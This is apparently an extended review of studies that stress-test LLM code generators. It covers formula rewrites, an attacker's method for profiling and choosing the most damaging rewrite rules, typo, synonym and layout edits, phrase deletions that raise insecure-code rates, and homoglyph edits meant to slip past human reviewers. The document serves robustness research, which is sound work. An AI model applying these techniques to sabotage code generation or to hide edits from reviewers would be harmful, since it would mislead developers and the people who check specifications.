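These problems probably explain few of the failures. They cannot explain GPT-4o's error with powers or GPT-4's errors with linear and quadratic equations, which give wrong answers for small, ordinary inputs. In 2024, whenever a program matched the reference on at least 90% of inputs, the experimenters checked by hand whether rounding had caused the mismatches. In 2026, the manual check was for wrong programs that had passed. The logarithm example shows that a program's mathematics can be right even when its outputs don't match, so the 2026 paper's statement that a detected mismatch guarantees that two programs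 are not equivalent is true only of their outputs.

### Results for seven equations

The 2024 experiment is the easier one to interpret. Sarker and colleagues used seven equations: one linear, one quadratic, three trigonometric and two logarithmic. They made 627 rewritten versions and asked each model for five programs per version, or 3,135 programs in all. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs. The robustness degree here is the share of those programs that matched the reference solution:

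| Distance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.40% | 85.05% |
| 2 | 51% | 63% |
| 3 | 33% | 54% |
| 4 | 16% | 51.37% |
| 5 | 15.59% | 36% |

When the experimenters simplified the formulas before sending them, both models scored 100%. The failures in the table therefore come from how the equations were written, not from weak models that fail on every wording.

The losses build up roughly as if each rewrite broke a fixed share of the programs that were still correct. If GPT-3.5 kept 70.4% of its correct programs at every step, it would score 70%, 50%, 35%, 25% and 17%, which is close to the table except at distance 4. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85%, 72%, 62%, 52% and 44%, somewhat better than its actual results. So there is no sign of a harmless number of rewrites, or of a threshold at which accuracy suddenly collapses.

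Quadratic equations were an exception. GPT-4 did best on them at distance 3, and both models had their highest average on them, 82.28% for GPT-4 and 46.33% for GPT-3.5. Both models scored lower on average on the linear equation, even though it is much simpler.

The 2024 paper also gives results by rule, whereas the 2026 paper reports none for individual rules:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
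| Swap the sides | 34.37% | 57.77% |
| Add a coefficient | 23.4% | 51.99% |
| Multiply by a coefficient | 23.41% | 51.06% |
| Subtract a coefficient | 21.82% | 41.21% |

Swapping sides did the least harm to both models, and subtraction did the most. Division harmed GPT-4 more than addition and multiplication did, but it harmed GPT-3.5 less than they did.

These figures don't show what each rule does by itself. GPT-4 scored 85.05% after a single rewrite, but no rule's score in the table is above 58%. The scores for each rule must therefore include formulas with several rewrites, in which other rules also did damage. To choose rules by the damage they do, an attacker would need to measure each one alone.

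### Results for a wider set of prompts

Sarker and colleagues used 33 of their 52 prompts in their 2026 assessment. Seven ask for a program that solves an equation, seven ask for the value of an expression, and six involve derivatives. The other 13 come from two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and MaTT. These averages exclude a separate set of 19 specifications, which includes the array prompt.

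They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama, all released by 2024. They also ran the two GPT models with two prompting methods, making eight set-ups in total. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction such as "Let's solve this step-by-step", and Deeply Understanding Problems (DUP) is meant to stop a model from misreading the question.

GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting had the highest average robustness degree, 87.4%, and plain GPT-4o was second at 83.87%. The average over all eight set-ups was 54.05% on rewritten formulas, so the other six must have averaged about 44%. Every set-up did worse as the distance grew. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting lost the least, an average of 3.45% per rewrite, while GPT-3.5 lost 9.52%. If those are percentage points, five rewrites would lower the score by about 17 points for GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting and about 48 points for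 GPT-3.5.

Some of the low scores have little to do with formulas. Like CodeLlama, Llama 3.1 wrote programs that never read their input, about 150 of them. GPT-3.5 with DUP left out the inputs in 18 cases, and in another 22 it wrote a C program containing only a comment with the instruction to generate code. All of these counted as failures, so the results for GPT-4o are better evidence about rewriting than those for the Llama models.

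On rewritten formulas, models averaged 42.86% for reasoning prompts and 83.80% for translation prompts. Sarker and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they have to work on the formula, and the gravity example makes this plausible. But rewriting explains only part of the 41-point gap, because reasoning prompts were harder to begin with. Compared with the original formulas, scores fell by roughly 30% on reasoning prompts and 8% on translation prompts. If these are relative drops, the original scores were about 61% and 91%. If they are percentage points, the original scores were about 73% and 92%. Either way, roughly half to three quarters of the gap existed before the rewriting.

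The two groups also received different kinds of rewrites. Based on the paper's prompt counts, at least 10 of the 12 translation prompts contain an expression, while at least 16 of the 21 reasoning prompts contain an equation. Expression rules add something and immediately remove it, so a program that copies the result is still correct. Equation rules can leave the unknown mixed with other terms on both sides. Part of the larger drop on reasoning prompts may therefore come from harsher rewrites. A fairer test would apply the same rule to the same formula in both kinds of prompt, which the gravity pair makes possible.

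No one seems to have published a test of formula rewrites on code generators released in 2026. Two recent studies come close. Papadakis and Le Traon (2026) tested ten models on altered task descriptions, but they changed the English rather than formulas. They suggest that benchmarks with very short descriptions may exaggerate how sensitive models are, because little else in the prompt repeats the information. Many formula prompts have the same weakness, since they state the formula once. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave models equivalent versions of advanced competition problems, but asked them to solve the problems rather than write programs.

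The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o probably overstate how much these rewrites would hurt current models. Undoing the rewrites takes only school algebra. The 2026 paper tested only one model trained to reason before it answers, o4-mini, and its performance fell very little even under the strongest attack.

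## How an attacker picks the most damaging formula rewrites

Some rewrite rules harm a code generator far more than others, so an attacker who picks rules at random makes many rewrites that have little effect. Sarker and colleagues designed an attack that produces fewer of these weak rewrites. The attacker first measures how much each rule alone lowers a model's score, a step called profiling, and then favours the most harmful rules when building new formulas.

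The attacker tries to do the most damage with the fewest rewrites. Using few rewrites matters when the attack has to stay hidden, because a reviewer may accept x + b = a^b + b but will probably question a formula with five unnecessary operations.

### Profiling the rules

Profiling starts with a list of rules and a set of prompts. For each rule, the attacker does the following:

1. Measure the model's robustness degree on each prompt with its original formula.
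2. Apply the rule to the formula and measure the degree again.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and add up these losses over all the prompts.
4. Divide the total by the number of rules. The result is the rule's weight.

For example, if 80% of the programs are correct with the original formula and 50% are correct after the attacker adds a term to both sides, that prompt adds 0.30 to the addition rule's total.

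To give an average loss per prompt, step 4 should divide by the number of prompts, not the number of rules. This error does not affect the attack, because every rule has the same divisor and only the relative weights matter. A more serious problem is that the printed algorithm does not correct for some rules applying to fewer formulas than others. Reordering a sum, for instance, requires a formula that contains one. Suppose one rule causes a loss of 0.10 on each of 20 prompts, and another applies to only five prompts but causes a loss of 0.30 on each. The totals are 2.0 and 1.5, so the rule that does less damage per prompt gets the larger weight.

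Profiling takes fairly few requests. With 18 rules, 20 prompts and five runs each, it needs about 1,800, plus 100 for the original formulas. The attacker does this once and can then rewrite any number of formulas without sending the model another prompt.

### Four ways to draw rules

To build a formula at distance D, the attacker draws a rule, applies it, and repeats until the formula has had D rewrites. Sarker and colleagues compare four ways of drawing:

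- **NaiveUniform** gives every rule the same chance and accepts whatever formula results.
- **Uniform** also gives every rule the same chance, but ensures that no shorter sequence of rewrites could have produced the formula.
- **Weighted** makes the same check and draws each rule with a probability proportional to its weight.
- **Top-K** makes the same check and draws only from the rules with the largest weights, giving each of them the same chance. Sarker and colleagues used the top half of the rules.

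The check is needed because rewrites can undo each other. For example, adding a to both sides of a × x + b = 0, swapping the sides and then subtracting a from both sides gives 0 = a × x + b, the same result as swapping the sides alone.

The attacker's program rules out such cases by generating the formulas in order of distance, keeping a list of them, and discarding any it has already reached with fewer rewrites. The list can become very long, but building it requires no requests to a model.

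Cancellation is common enough to matter. If an attacker rewrites an equation with two coefficients twice, each time drawing one of the five rules from the 2024 experiment at random and then, if the rule needs one, a coefficient, the second rewrite will undo the first 12% of the time. In those cases, NaiveUniform would count the formula as two rewrites away from the original, although the model would receive the original prompt.

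### A worked example

Suppose profiling shows that four rules lower the robustness degree by 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The average loss from one rewrite depends on how the attacker draws:

- Uniform: (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.15
- Weighted: the weights add up to 0.60, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12, and the average loss is 0.225
- Top-K with the top two rules: (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.25

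The differences grow with repeated rewriting. If each rewrite breaks the same share of the programs that are still correct, after three rewrites 61% remain correct under Uniform, 47% under Weighted and 42% under Top-K.

Profiling helps only if some rules do more damage than others. The average loss from a weighted draw is m + v/m, where m is the mean of the rules' losses and v is their variance. Here m is 0.15 and v is 0.01125, which gives 0.225 again. If every rule did the same damage, v would be zero and Weighted would do no better than Uniform.

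Top-K doesn't always beat Weighted. If one rule does 0.60 damage and the other three do none, Weighted always picks the harmful rule and does 0.60 damage per rewrite, while drawing from the top two rules averages only 0.30. An attacker could avoid this by keeping only the most harmful rule, but that leaves little variety, and a rule such as swapping sides undoes itself when applied twice.

### Results on GPT-3.5

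Sarker and colleagues compared the four strategies on GPT-3.5, which was cheaper to run than the other GPT set-ups and did better than the open models. They report results for reasoning prompts, the kind on which models had already proved less robust. The averages below cover distances one to five:

| Strategy | Average robustness degree | Rewrites needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| NaiveUniform | 36.13% | 4 |
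| Uniform | 30.17% | 3 |
| Weighted | 17.54% | 2 |
| Top-K | 14.64% | 2 |

Preventing cancellation lowered the average by about 6 points. Using the weights lowered it by almost 13 more, so knowing which rules do harm had about twice the effect of avoiding wasted rewrites. Restricting the draw to the top half of the rules added only 3 points to the average damage, but it took fewer rewrites to reach low robustness. Top-K brought the robustness degree down to 10% with three rewrites, whereas Weighted needed five. NaiveUniform would have needed more than five to get below 25%.

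These scores measure correctness, so they also reflect errors that GPT-3.5 would have made without an attack. The four strategies can still be compared because they all targeted the same model. GPT-3.5 wrote fewer than half as many correct programs under Top-K as under Uniform.

### Weaknesses in the design

Sarker and colleagues say they computed the profile on GPT-3.5, but they don't say which prompts they used. If they profiled the rules on the same prompts they later attacked, the results for Weighted and Top-K are probably too good. Some rules will have scored high by chance, and they would keep part of that advantage when tested again on the same prompts.

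In the worked example, suppose all four rules cause an average loss of 0.15 over all possible prompts, and the measured losses differ only because of which prompts were chosen. Top-K would still cause a loss of 0.25 per rewrite on those prompts, but only 0.15 on new ones. To avoid overestimating the attack this way, an experimenter can profile the rules on half the prompts and attack the other half. Luck seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30% and 15%, since some rules should do more damage than others. In 2024, GPT-4's score was about 17 points lower with subtraction than with swapping sides, though those scores included formulas with several rewrites.

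The published algorithm also doesn't explain how to handle a rule with a negative weight. A rewrite can help a model, which gives the rule a negative loss that can't serve as a probability. The attacker could set negative weights to zero or raise all the weights by the same amount until none is negative. The choice hardly matters if only a few rules are affected. With losses of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.05, the first option gives an average loss of 0.241 per draw and the second gives 0.229, compared with 0.125 for Uniform.

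Many rules could have negative weights, depending on how one reads the algorithm. The paper's text describes the loss as a fall from the original prompt's score, but the formula's symbols, as defined earlier in the paper, make the baseline the average score over all of a prompt's rewritten versions. Under the formula, any rule milder than average would get a negative weight. The losses in the worked example would become 0.15, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.10. If the negative weights were set to zero, Weighted would lower the score by an average of 0.275 per draw, which is more than Top-K would. Top-K did better in the experiment, which is weak evidence for the reading in the text.

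Profiling tests each rule alone, so it can't detect pairs of rules that do little harm separately but a lot together. A rule's effect may also depend on the formula, and a single weight for each rule averages over any such differences. For example, moving c to the other side of a quadratic equation led GPT-4 to use the wrong sign in the discriminant. That error can't occur with a linear equation, which has no discriminant.

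Another limitation is that the attacker doesn't check whether a formula works or use the result to choose the next one. This suits someone who can edit a specification but can't see the resulting program. An attacker with access to the same model could more simply try a few random formulas and keep one that makes it write a wrong program. Under Uniform, about 70% of GPT-3.5's programs were wrong. If failures were independent and equally likely for every prompt, at least one of two Uniform formulas would cause a failure 91% of the time, compared with 85% for a single Top-K formula. The real advantage would be smaller because some prompts still yield correct programs under most rewrites, but even this crude search might match profiling.

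### Attacking other models with the same profile

An attacker who can't query the victim cheaply could profile the rules on one model and use the most damaging ones against another. Sarker and colleagues took the Top-K rules from GPT-3.5 and applied them at distance 5 to reasoning prompts for GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4o, CodeLlama, Llama 3.1 and o4-mini. Every model did better when they simplified the formulas first, so the rewrites had lowered performance at least somewhat on all five.

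This shows that the rewritten formulas transfer between models, but it doesn't show that the profile does. Random rewrites also lower the scores of GPT-4o and the Llama models, and the published comparison doesn't include a Uniform attack on the other models, so readers can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing the rules well and how much came from applying any five rewrites.

Sarker and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that a profile should transfer reasonably well between similar models. Subtraction did the most harm to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two rankings differed mainly in the position of division. An attacker who took the top two rules from GPT-3.5 would have chosen subtraction and either addition or multiplication, which were almost tied. With those rules, GPT-4's average score would have been at most about five points higher than with the most damaging pair. But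 both models came from OpenAI, and rankings may be less alike for models from different companies.

Sarker and colleagues also used Top-K on the 19 specifications from Clover, a collection for testing whether models can write programs that a computer can verify. Each specification states what a program must do as formal conditions, like the prompt about two arrays with a common element. GPT-4o and o4-mini both became less robust as the distance grew. Clover was not part of the main comparison of strategies, so it is probably the better test of whether the chosen rules do harm on new prompts. However, the Clover results include no comparison with random rules.

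### Reasoning models

The attack had little effect on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On the main set of reasoning prompts, five Top-K rewrites lowered its robustness by only 1.95%. If that is a fall in percentage points from the score on the original formulas, it could easily be due to chance. Outside Clover there are 21 reasoning prompts, and five runs of each give 105 programs, so a difference of two programs would change the original score by 1.9 points. But o4-mini was also slower, taking about four times as long as GPT-4o and ten times as long as GPT-3.5 on comparable tasks.

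The rules had been chosen for the harm they did to GPT-3.5, so profiling o4-mini itself might reveal more damaging ones. But profiling requires more programs as models become more robust, because the attacker has to detect smaller losses. Suppose a model gets 95% of programs right and a rule lowers this by 2 points. For that loss to be twice its standard error, the attacker needs about 1,130 programs each with and without the rule, assuming independent runs. Testing 18 rules against one shared set of programs from the original formulas would take about 21,000 programs, and a rule that lowers accuracy by only 2 points is of little use to the attacker.

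Later reasoning models should be at least as good at school algebra as o4-mini, so these particular rules will probably do them little harm. A model's size alone is a weaker reason to expect robustness, since *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that bigger models were not necessarily more robust to reworded versions of general benchmarks.

Rewrites that go beyond school algebra may still cause errors. *TREAT* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested whether models could name a theorem from an unfamiliar but equivalent form of its formula. For example, a ≤ b can become the statement that the smallest value of (b − a − s)², over all s ≥ 0, is zero. The test used 960 such formulas, six for each of 160 theorems that all six models reported as known. The best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, named the right theorem in 60.73% of cases. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, scored 52.81%, higher than the 27B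 version's 46.98%.

Not all of those failures are due to the rewriting. Mazdarani and Toxtli had only the models' own reports that they knew the theorems, and did not score them on naming each theorem from its standard formula. Naming a theorem is also a different skill from writing a program, because a code generator can solve an equation correctly without being able to name it.

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing computer-checked proofs of university-level problems. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems to look very different while relying on the same mathematics, and most models solved the originals substantially more often than the new versions. The sample is small, and GPT-5.4 solved only 10.62% of the whole benchmark, so it probably solved too few of the originals to show a large drop. Some new versions may also be harder. One original defines a set as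 all the weighted averages of three points, while its new version defines it as "the smallest convex set" containing them, so a solver first has to connect the two descriptions.

An attacker could add rewrites like these to the list of rules and profile them in the same way. For example, x = a^b could become (x − a^b)² = 0, which has the same solution but no longer isolates x. A model that reasons first should handle that example easily. The optimization form used in *TREAT* would be a harder test, and o4-mini's result gives little indication of how a code generator would perform on it.

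## Small edits to the wording of a task

Most programming requests contain no formula, so an attacker has to change the English instead. The smallest edits change a letter, and larger ones replace a word or rewrite a sentence. Researchers disagree about which size of edit does the most damage, mainly because they applied edits of different strengths and counted failures differently.

### One task under ten edits

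In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried ten kinds of edit on the English descriptions in HumanEval and in MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems. One MBPP task is to write Python code that finds "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string", using a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The table shows part of that task after each edit, along with the relative drop in score across each full benchmark for the Python version of CodeGen 16B, which had the highest original scores of the models tested. A negative drop means the score rose.

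| Edit | Part of the example after the edit | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | "find All woRds whicH are" | 42% | 35% |
| Added or missing spaces | "words w hichare at least" | 42% | 29% |
| Typos from nearby keys | "are ar leasy 4 characters" | 38% | 31% |
| Swapped letters | "at elast 4 chraacters long" | 32% | 25% |
| Synonyms substituted | "4 character long in a chain" | 34% | 43% |
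| Synonyms inserted | "find discover all words" | 26% | 29% |
| Changed word endings | "found all word which was" | 12% | 2% |
| Translation into German and back | "words in a string at least 4 characters" | 20% | 5% |
| Past tense | "which was at least 4" | 0% | 1% |
| Future tense | "which will be at least 4" | −2% | 2% |

One HumanEval task asks for the decimal part of a number and gives the example of 3.5 becoming 0.5. When the prompt contained typos such as "Retuxn the decimal pert", CodeGen wrote a program that splits the number into its whole and decimal parts and then adds them back together, which returns the original number.

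In another case, the edit arguably improved the prompt. An MBPP description asked, in broken English, whether the numbers in a list are all different. Translating it into German and back produced "see if all numbers differ from each other". InCoder 6B, another early code generator, solved the task with the original wording but swapped True and False when given the translated one.

The table exaggerates how much more harm typos and synonyms do than back-translation and tense changes. Under ReCode's worst-case scoring, the model had to solve all five versions of each random edit, but only one version of back-translation and tense changes, which produce the same text every time. Changed word endings did little harm even with five versions, so models probably tolerate bad grammar.

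Liu and colleagues applied each edit only once per task, and most of the drops were much smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported. For CodeGen 2B on HumanEval, the drop was 7% instead of 37% with synonym substitution, 5% instead of 32% with swapped letters, and 10% instead of 29% with typos. Only random capitals stayed nearly as harmful, with a drop of 27% instead of 34%. The model had solved 41 tasks before the edits, so the difference between a 7% and a 10% drop is a single task.

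### The case for word edits

Liu and colleagues concluded that word edits hurt code generators most and sentence edits least. They tested six small open models with ReCode's edits and six more from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models. Most of OpenAttack's methods search for damaging substitutions instead of choosing words at random.

Their clearest evidence comes from Llama 3 8B on MBPP, where the median relative drop was 24% for word edits, 5% for character edits and 0.5% for sentence edits. The 24% median falls in a wide gap between two groups of word edits. ReCode's three caused drops of 0.7% to 7.9%, and OpenAttack's three caused drops of 40% to 45%.

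OpenAttack's only pure character edit reduced performance by 44%, about as much as its word edits did, so the choice of toolkit mattered far more than the size of the edit. Most of the difference between the medians for word and character edits arises because three of the six word edits came from OpenAttack, but only one of the five character edits did. With ReCode's edits alone, the median drop is 3.9% for word edits and 3.5% for character edits.

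Another puzzle in the OpenAttack results is that the same six methods reduced Llama 3's performance by at most 3.2% on HumanEval but by at least 40% on MBPP. Such similar drops on MBPP from six different methods suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the altered descriptions were put back into the prompts.

Some of the large drops reported for other models look like errors in the comparison. On HumanEval, three OpenAttack methods each have a reported drop of 45% for InCoder 1B, which matches a fall from 31 solved tasks to 17. But InCoder solved 31 tasks only when the prompt contained half of the solution. It solved 17 from the unaltered descriptions alone. If the altered prompts contained no partial solution, the edits did not reduce the number of tasks it solved.

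The evidence that sentence edits do little harm is also weaker than it looks, because most of them barely change the sentence. Two of the four change the tense of a verb, and one adds a blank line after the description. Only back-translation rewords the sentence, and it lowered Llama 3's score on HumanEval by 15%, nearly as much as synonym substitution (17%) and more than typos (5%).

### Edits that people would really make

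Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) got almost the opposite ranking in *NLPerturbator*. They first listed 25 kinds of edit and asked 52 people who had used language models to write code whether each one occurs in practice. A majority said that 18 of them do. Synonym substitution had the most support, at 96%, but respondents rejected inserted synonyms, such as "find discover", and several ways of scrambling letters.

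Chen, Li and colleagues then generated the edits automatically, and two of the authors checked every edited prompt. They rewrote by hand any that looked unnatural or did not contain the intended edit. Six open models, the largest with 15.5 billion parameters, wrote 15 programs for each prompt. These are the relative drops in the average pass@1 for seven of the edits:

| Edit | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
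|---|---|---|
| Rephrased sentence | 6% | 2% |
| Space inside a word | 6% | 1% |
| Typos from nearby keys | 5% | 3% |
| Request turned into a question | 5% | 6% |
| Synonyms substituted | 2% | 2% |
| Active and passive voice exchanged | 1% | 4% |
| Extra capital letters | 1% | 0% |

(The synonym row uses the scores of the six models. The paper's printed averages for synonyms, 18.3% on HumanEval and 27.7% on MBPP, don't match those scores, which average 31.2% and 46.3%.)

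Turning a request into a question lowered pass rates more than any other edit on MBPP and more than most on HumanEval. The worst drop was InCoder's on MBPP, from 19.7% to 15.6%. In one case, adding "Can you" to a request for a function that checks whether a number is odd led WizardCoder to return True for even numbers. Pass rates don't show where the model went wrong, so *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) also examines the model's uncertainty while it reasons.

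Repeating a single word can also change the generated program. StarCoder wrote a correct program for counting the distinct letters in a string regardless of case. When the description contained "it it" instead of "it", StarCoder's program counted uppercase and lowercase letters separately, although an example in the prompt showed that "xyzXYZ" has three distinct letters.

Three differences in method explain most of the disagreement with ReCode:

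- **Strength.** ReCode gave each letter a 35% chance of becoming a capital. *NLPerturbator* aimed for edits that look natural, and its extra capitals had almost no effect.
- **Quality of the synonyms.** ReCode kept substitutions such as "chain" for "string", whereas Chen, Li and colleagues replaced bad synonyms by hand.
- **Scoring.** ReCode required success on all five versions of a random edit. *NLPerturbator* used one version and averaged over 15 programs.

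The effect also depends on the benchmark, but the more affected benchmark differs between studies. In ReCode, edits to the description caused an average worst-case drop of 75% on MBPP and 61% on HumanEval. In *NLPerturbator*, the average drop was about 3% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions are more fragile, since HumanEval's average 47 words and MBPP's average 18.

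No size of edit consistently does the most damage. Typos did clear damage in both ReCode and NLPerturbator. Using poor synonyms or rephrasing a sentence can do as much damage as a typo. Good synonyms do little damage, and changing the tense does almost none.

Combining edits seems to help an attacker only a little. In *NLPerturbator*, missing letters and typos together did about as much damage as typos alone, although each kind of edit appeared half as often in the combination. *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of edits from different categories on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Overall, the combinations were only marginally more effective than single edits, but in some cases two edits exploited different weaknesses and worked better together.

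### Layout

An attacker can also change only the layout of a prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on prompts that already contained the first half of the solution. They replaced spaces with tabs, split the longest line, added blank lines and turned the description into code comments. Across nine models, the average worst-case drop was 43% on HumanEval and 46% on MBPP.

One prompt contained half of a function that squares some entries of a list, cubes others, leaves the rest unchanged and adds them all up. When the prompt ended with an extra blank line, CodeGen 16B left out the entries that should stay unchanged, so the sum was wrong. The blank line doesn't change how Python runs the code, but a model that continues text from left to right may treat it as the end of a block of code.

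Changes in layout can also improve results. When Liu and colleagues replaced spaces with tabs, the number of HumanEval tasks that CodeLlama 7B solved rose from 31 to 92, so the original layout had evidently lowered its score. A problem with the set-up may also explain why CodeLlama solved only 9 of the 164 tasks (5.5%) from the descriptions alone, while Chen, Li and colleagues measured 30.5% for a model of the same family and size. The reported 89% drop for CodeLlama when word endings change is a loss of eight tasks out of nine, which is weak evidence about the effect of word endings.

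### Leaving out a phrase

A missing phrase is harder to notice than a typo, and it may make a program insecure without stopping it from working. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues tested this with 150 requests for programs in which security matters. They used a parser to divide each request into grammatical phrases, then made versions with one phrase removed. These are not meaning-preserving rewrites, because the missing phrase may be a requirement, such as that input must be valid.

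Three open models chosen in July 2025 (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote 40,230 programs in C, Java and Python. The researchers then checked the programs with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of security flaw. In Python, it flagged 37% to 41% of the programs written from the original requests and 39% to 45% of those written from the shortened ones. The paper's text describes the shortened Python requests as safer, which contradicts its figures. In C, CodeQL flagged fewer than 2% of programs for both versions of the requests. In Java, the rate hardly changed for Qwen and Phi-4 but rose from 5.5% to 9.6% for Athene-V2.

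In Python, the most harmful deletions removed short question or linking phrases, such as "how". CodeQL flagged 70% to 85% of the resulting programs, depending on the model. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 27 shortened requests, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

In Python, the share of insecure programs rose as the deleted phrase came from later sentences, reaching 100% for Qwen and Phi-4 when it came from the sixth. Cicalese and colleagues suggest that later sentences contain the conditions that keep a program safe.

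A simpler explanation is that only long requests have a sixth sentence, and long requests may describe programs that models tend to write insecurely anyway. The statistical test compared these deletions with all the other deletions, not with the original versions of the same requests. The overall increase in Python has a similar problem, because a long request contains more phrases, produces more shortened versions and so counts for more in the average. Comparing each shortened request with its own original would show how much of the risk comes from the deletion.

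### Checking that the meaning survives

Rewriting a formula through permitted steps proves that the new version is equivalent, because each step keeps the solutions the same. English has no comparable rules for rewording a task. ReCode and *NLPerturbator* both took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by shared meanings, but words that are synonyms in some contexts, such as "string" and "chain", are not interchangeable in a request about text.

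A person or a model has to judge whether the edited description still describes the same program. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and edited prompts to five people who knew Python. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five said the edit had preserved the meaning exactly. The prompts' average naturalness rating fell from 0.92 to 0.80 on MBPP and to 0.75 on HumanEval, mostly because of typos and random capitals.

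A 10% rate of doubtful edits can affect far more than 10% of tasks when a model has to solve five versions of each one. If one version in ten changed the meaning and the versions were independent, 41% of tasks would have at least one changed version. That is about as large as the biggest drops from any single kind of edit for CodeGen 16B. The real effect must be smaller, because many of the doubtful edits changed the meaning only slightly and the examples in a prompt often make the task clear. Even so, some of the measured fragility probably comes from descriptions that no longer state the task correctly.

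Liu and colleagues checked 381 of their 38,692 edited items by hand. They found that ReCode's edits generally kept the meaning, while OpenAttack's synonym and character edits sometimes damaged it. The edits that reduced Llama 3's performance on MBPP the most were therefore also the ones most likely to have changed the task. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the meaning was damaged, and their sample had only about 11 items for each of the 34 kinds of edit, which is too few to estimate an error rate for any one kind.

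One of OpenAttack's character edits replaces the Latin letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A person reading the prompt would see no change, but the two letters are encoded differently, so the model receives different tokens. This may be the best small edit for getting past a human reviewer, though a simple check for unexpected alphabets would catch it.

*NLPerturbator* had the most thorough check, because its authors read every edited prompt. Only 21% of the automatic synonym substitutions on HumanEval and 41% on MBPP looked natural. In one prompt about odd numbers, the software replaced "odd" with "queer". In a test with the unrepaired prompts, many of these mistakes would have counted against the models.

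Automatic similarity scores can't replace this kind of reading. Wang and colleagues used a neural network to compare the original and edited descriptions. Random capitals scored a perfect 1.00, although they were among the most damaging edits, while synonym substitution scored 0.84 to 0.88. Such scores measure how close two texts are overall, but changing a single word, as in "at least 4 characters" to "at most 4 characters", can change what the program must do.

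Language models can check far more prompts than people can. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 100 examples of each edit on each benchmark and had three experts label a smaller sample of the riskiest edits. They found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. This standard is looser than ReCode's, since an edit passes if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and was also a judge of them, so its judgments may have been too lenient.

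### Effects on newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, alongside several open models. Their main comparison uses six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of edit, the table gives the fall in accuracy from the most damaging variant, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
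|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt the strongest models in the test almost as much as they hurt a small open one. Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt seriously hurt Llama 3.1 8B but had very little effect on the two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues call the first column "word-level", although it covers typos and misplaced spaces, which Liu and colleagues would count as character edits. Someone who compared only the labels would wrongly conclude that the two studies agree about the danger of changing words.

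Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. This may reflect real robustness, but Romanou and colleagues offer two other explanations. The language model that wrote the paraphrases may have put the questions into more standard English, and models may handle text written by other models more easily. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason.

Each of these figures is for the worst variant in its group, so it is an upper estimate of the average effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so chance may explain some of the changed answers, especially for GPT-5, which they could not set to temperature 0.

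The multiple-choice results don't carry over directly to code, because a program has to use the exact function name that the tests call. If a typo changes that name in the prompt and the model copies the typo, the program will fail every test even if its logic is right. ReCode avoided this problem by leaving function names, variable names and data types unchanged when it edited descriptions, so an experiment that edits the whole prompt should find larger drops in performance.

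Evidence about paraphrased programming tasks on recent models is limited, but it does not suggest large average losses. In the test of 38 application-level tasks, GPT-5.2 scored higher on paraphrased requirements than on the originals. Paul and colleagues published their study of word substitutions in November 2026, but tested models that were several years old. For a strong model from late 2025, an ordinary paraphrase probably changes the average pass rate by a few percentage points in either direction. Typos confined to the English description might lower it somewhat more, perhaps by 5 to 10 points if the multiple-choice results are a fair guide.

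## Rewriting the whole description or adding misleading text

An attacker can go beyond changing a few words by having a language model retell the whole task as a story or add a few lines of bad advice to it. This takes one short instruction and no skill. But a model that can rewrite everything may also change the task by accident. If it does, a failed test is no longer evidence against the code generator.

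### Problems retold as stories and games

Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, took 100 LiveCodeBench problems that come from the practice site LeetCode. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrite each problem in five ways:

- as a story, leaving the examples and constraints as they were
- as a game, with players or robots facing a challenge
- in another domain, so that an array of integers might become a list of salaries
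- with more confusing examples that were still meant to be correct
- with distracting constraints, which were meant to sound realistic but make no difference

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared each version with the original and scored from 0 to 10 how well it preserved the task. The average scores were 8.89 for stories, 8.01 for games, 7.07 for new domains, 6.71 for altered examples and 3.82 for distracting constraints.

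Nine models attempted every version. In one problem, each passenger's details are stored in a string, and the task is to count the passengers over 60. Claude 3.7 solved the original, but its program for the game version read the age one character too far to the right. For the record 7868190130M7522, it would read the age as 52 instead of 75.

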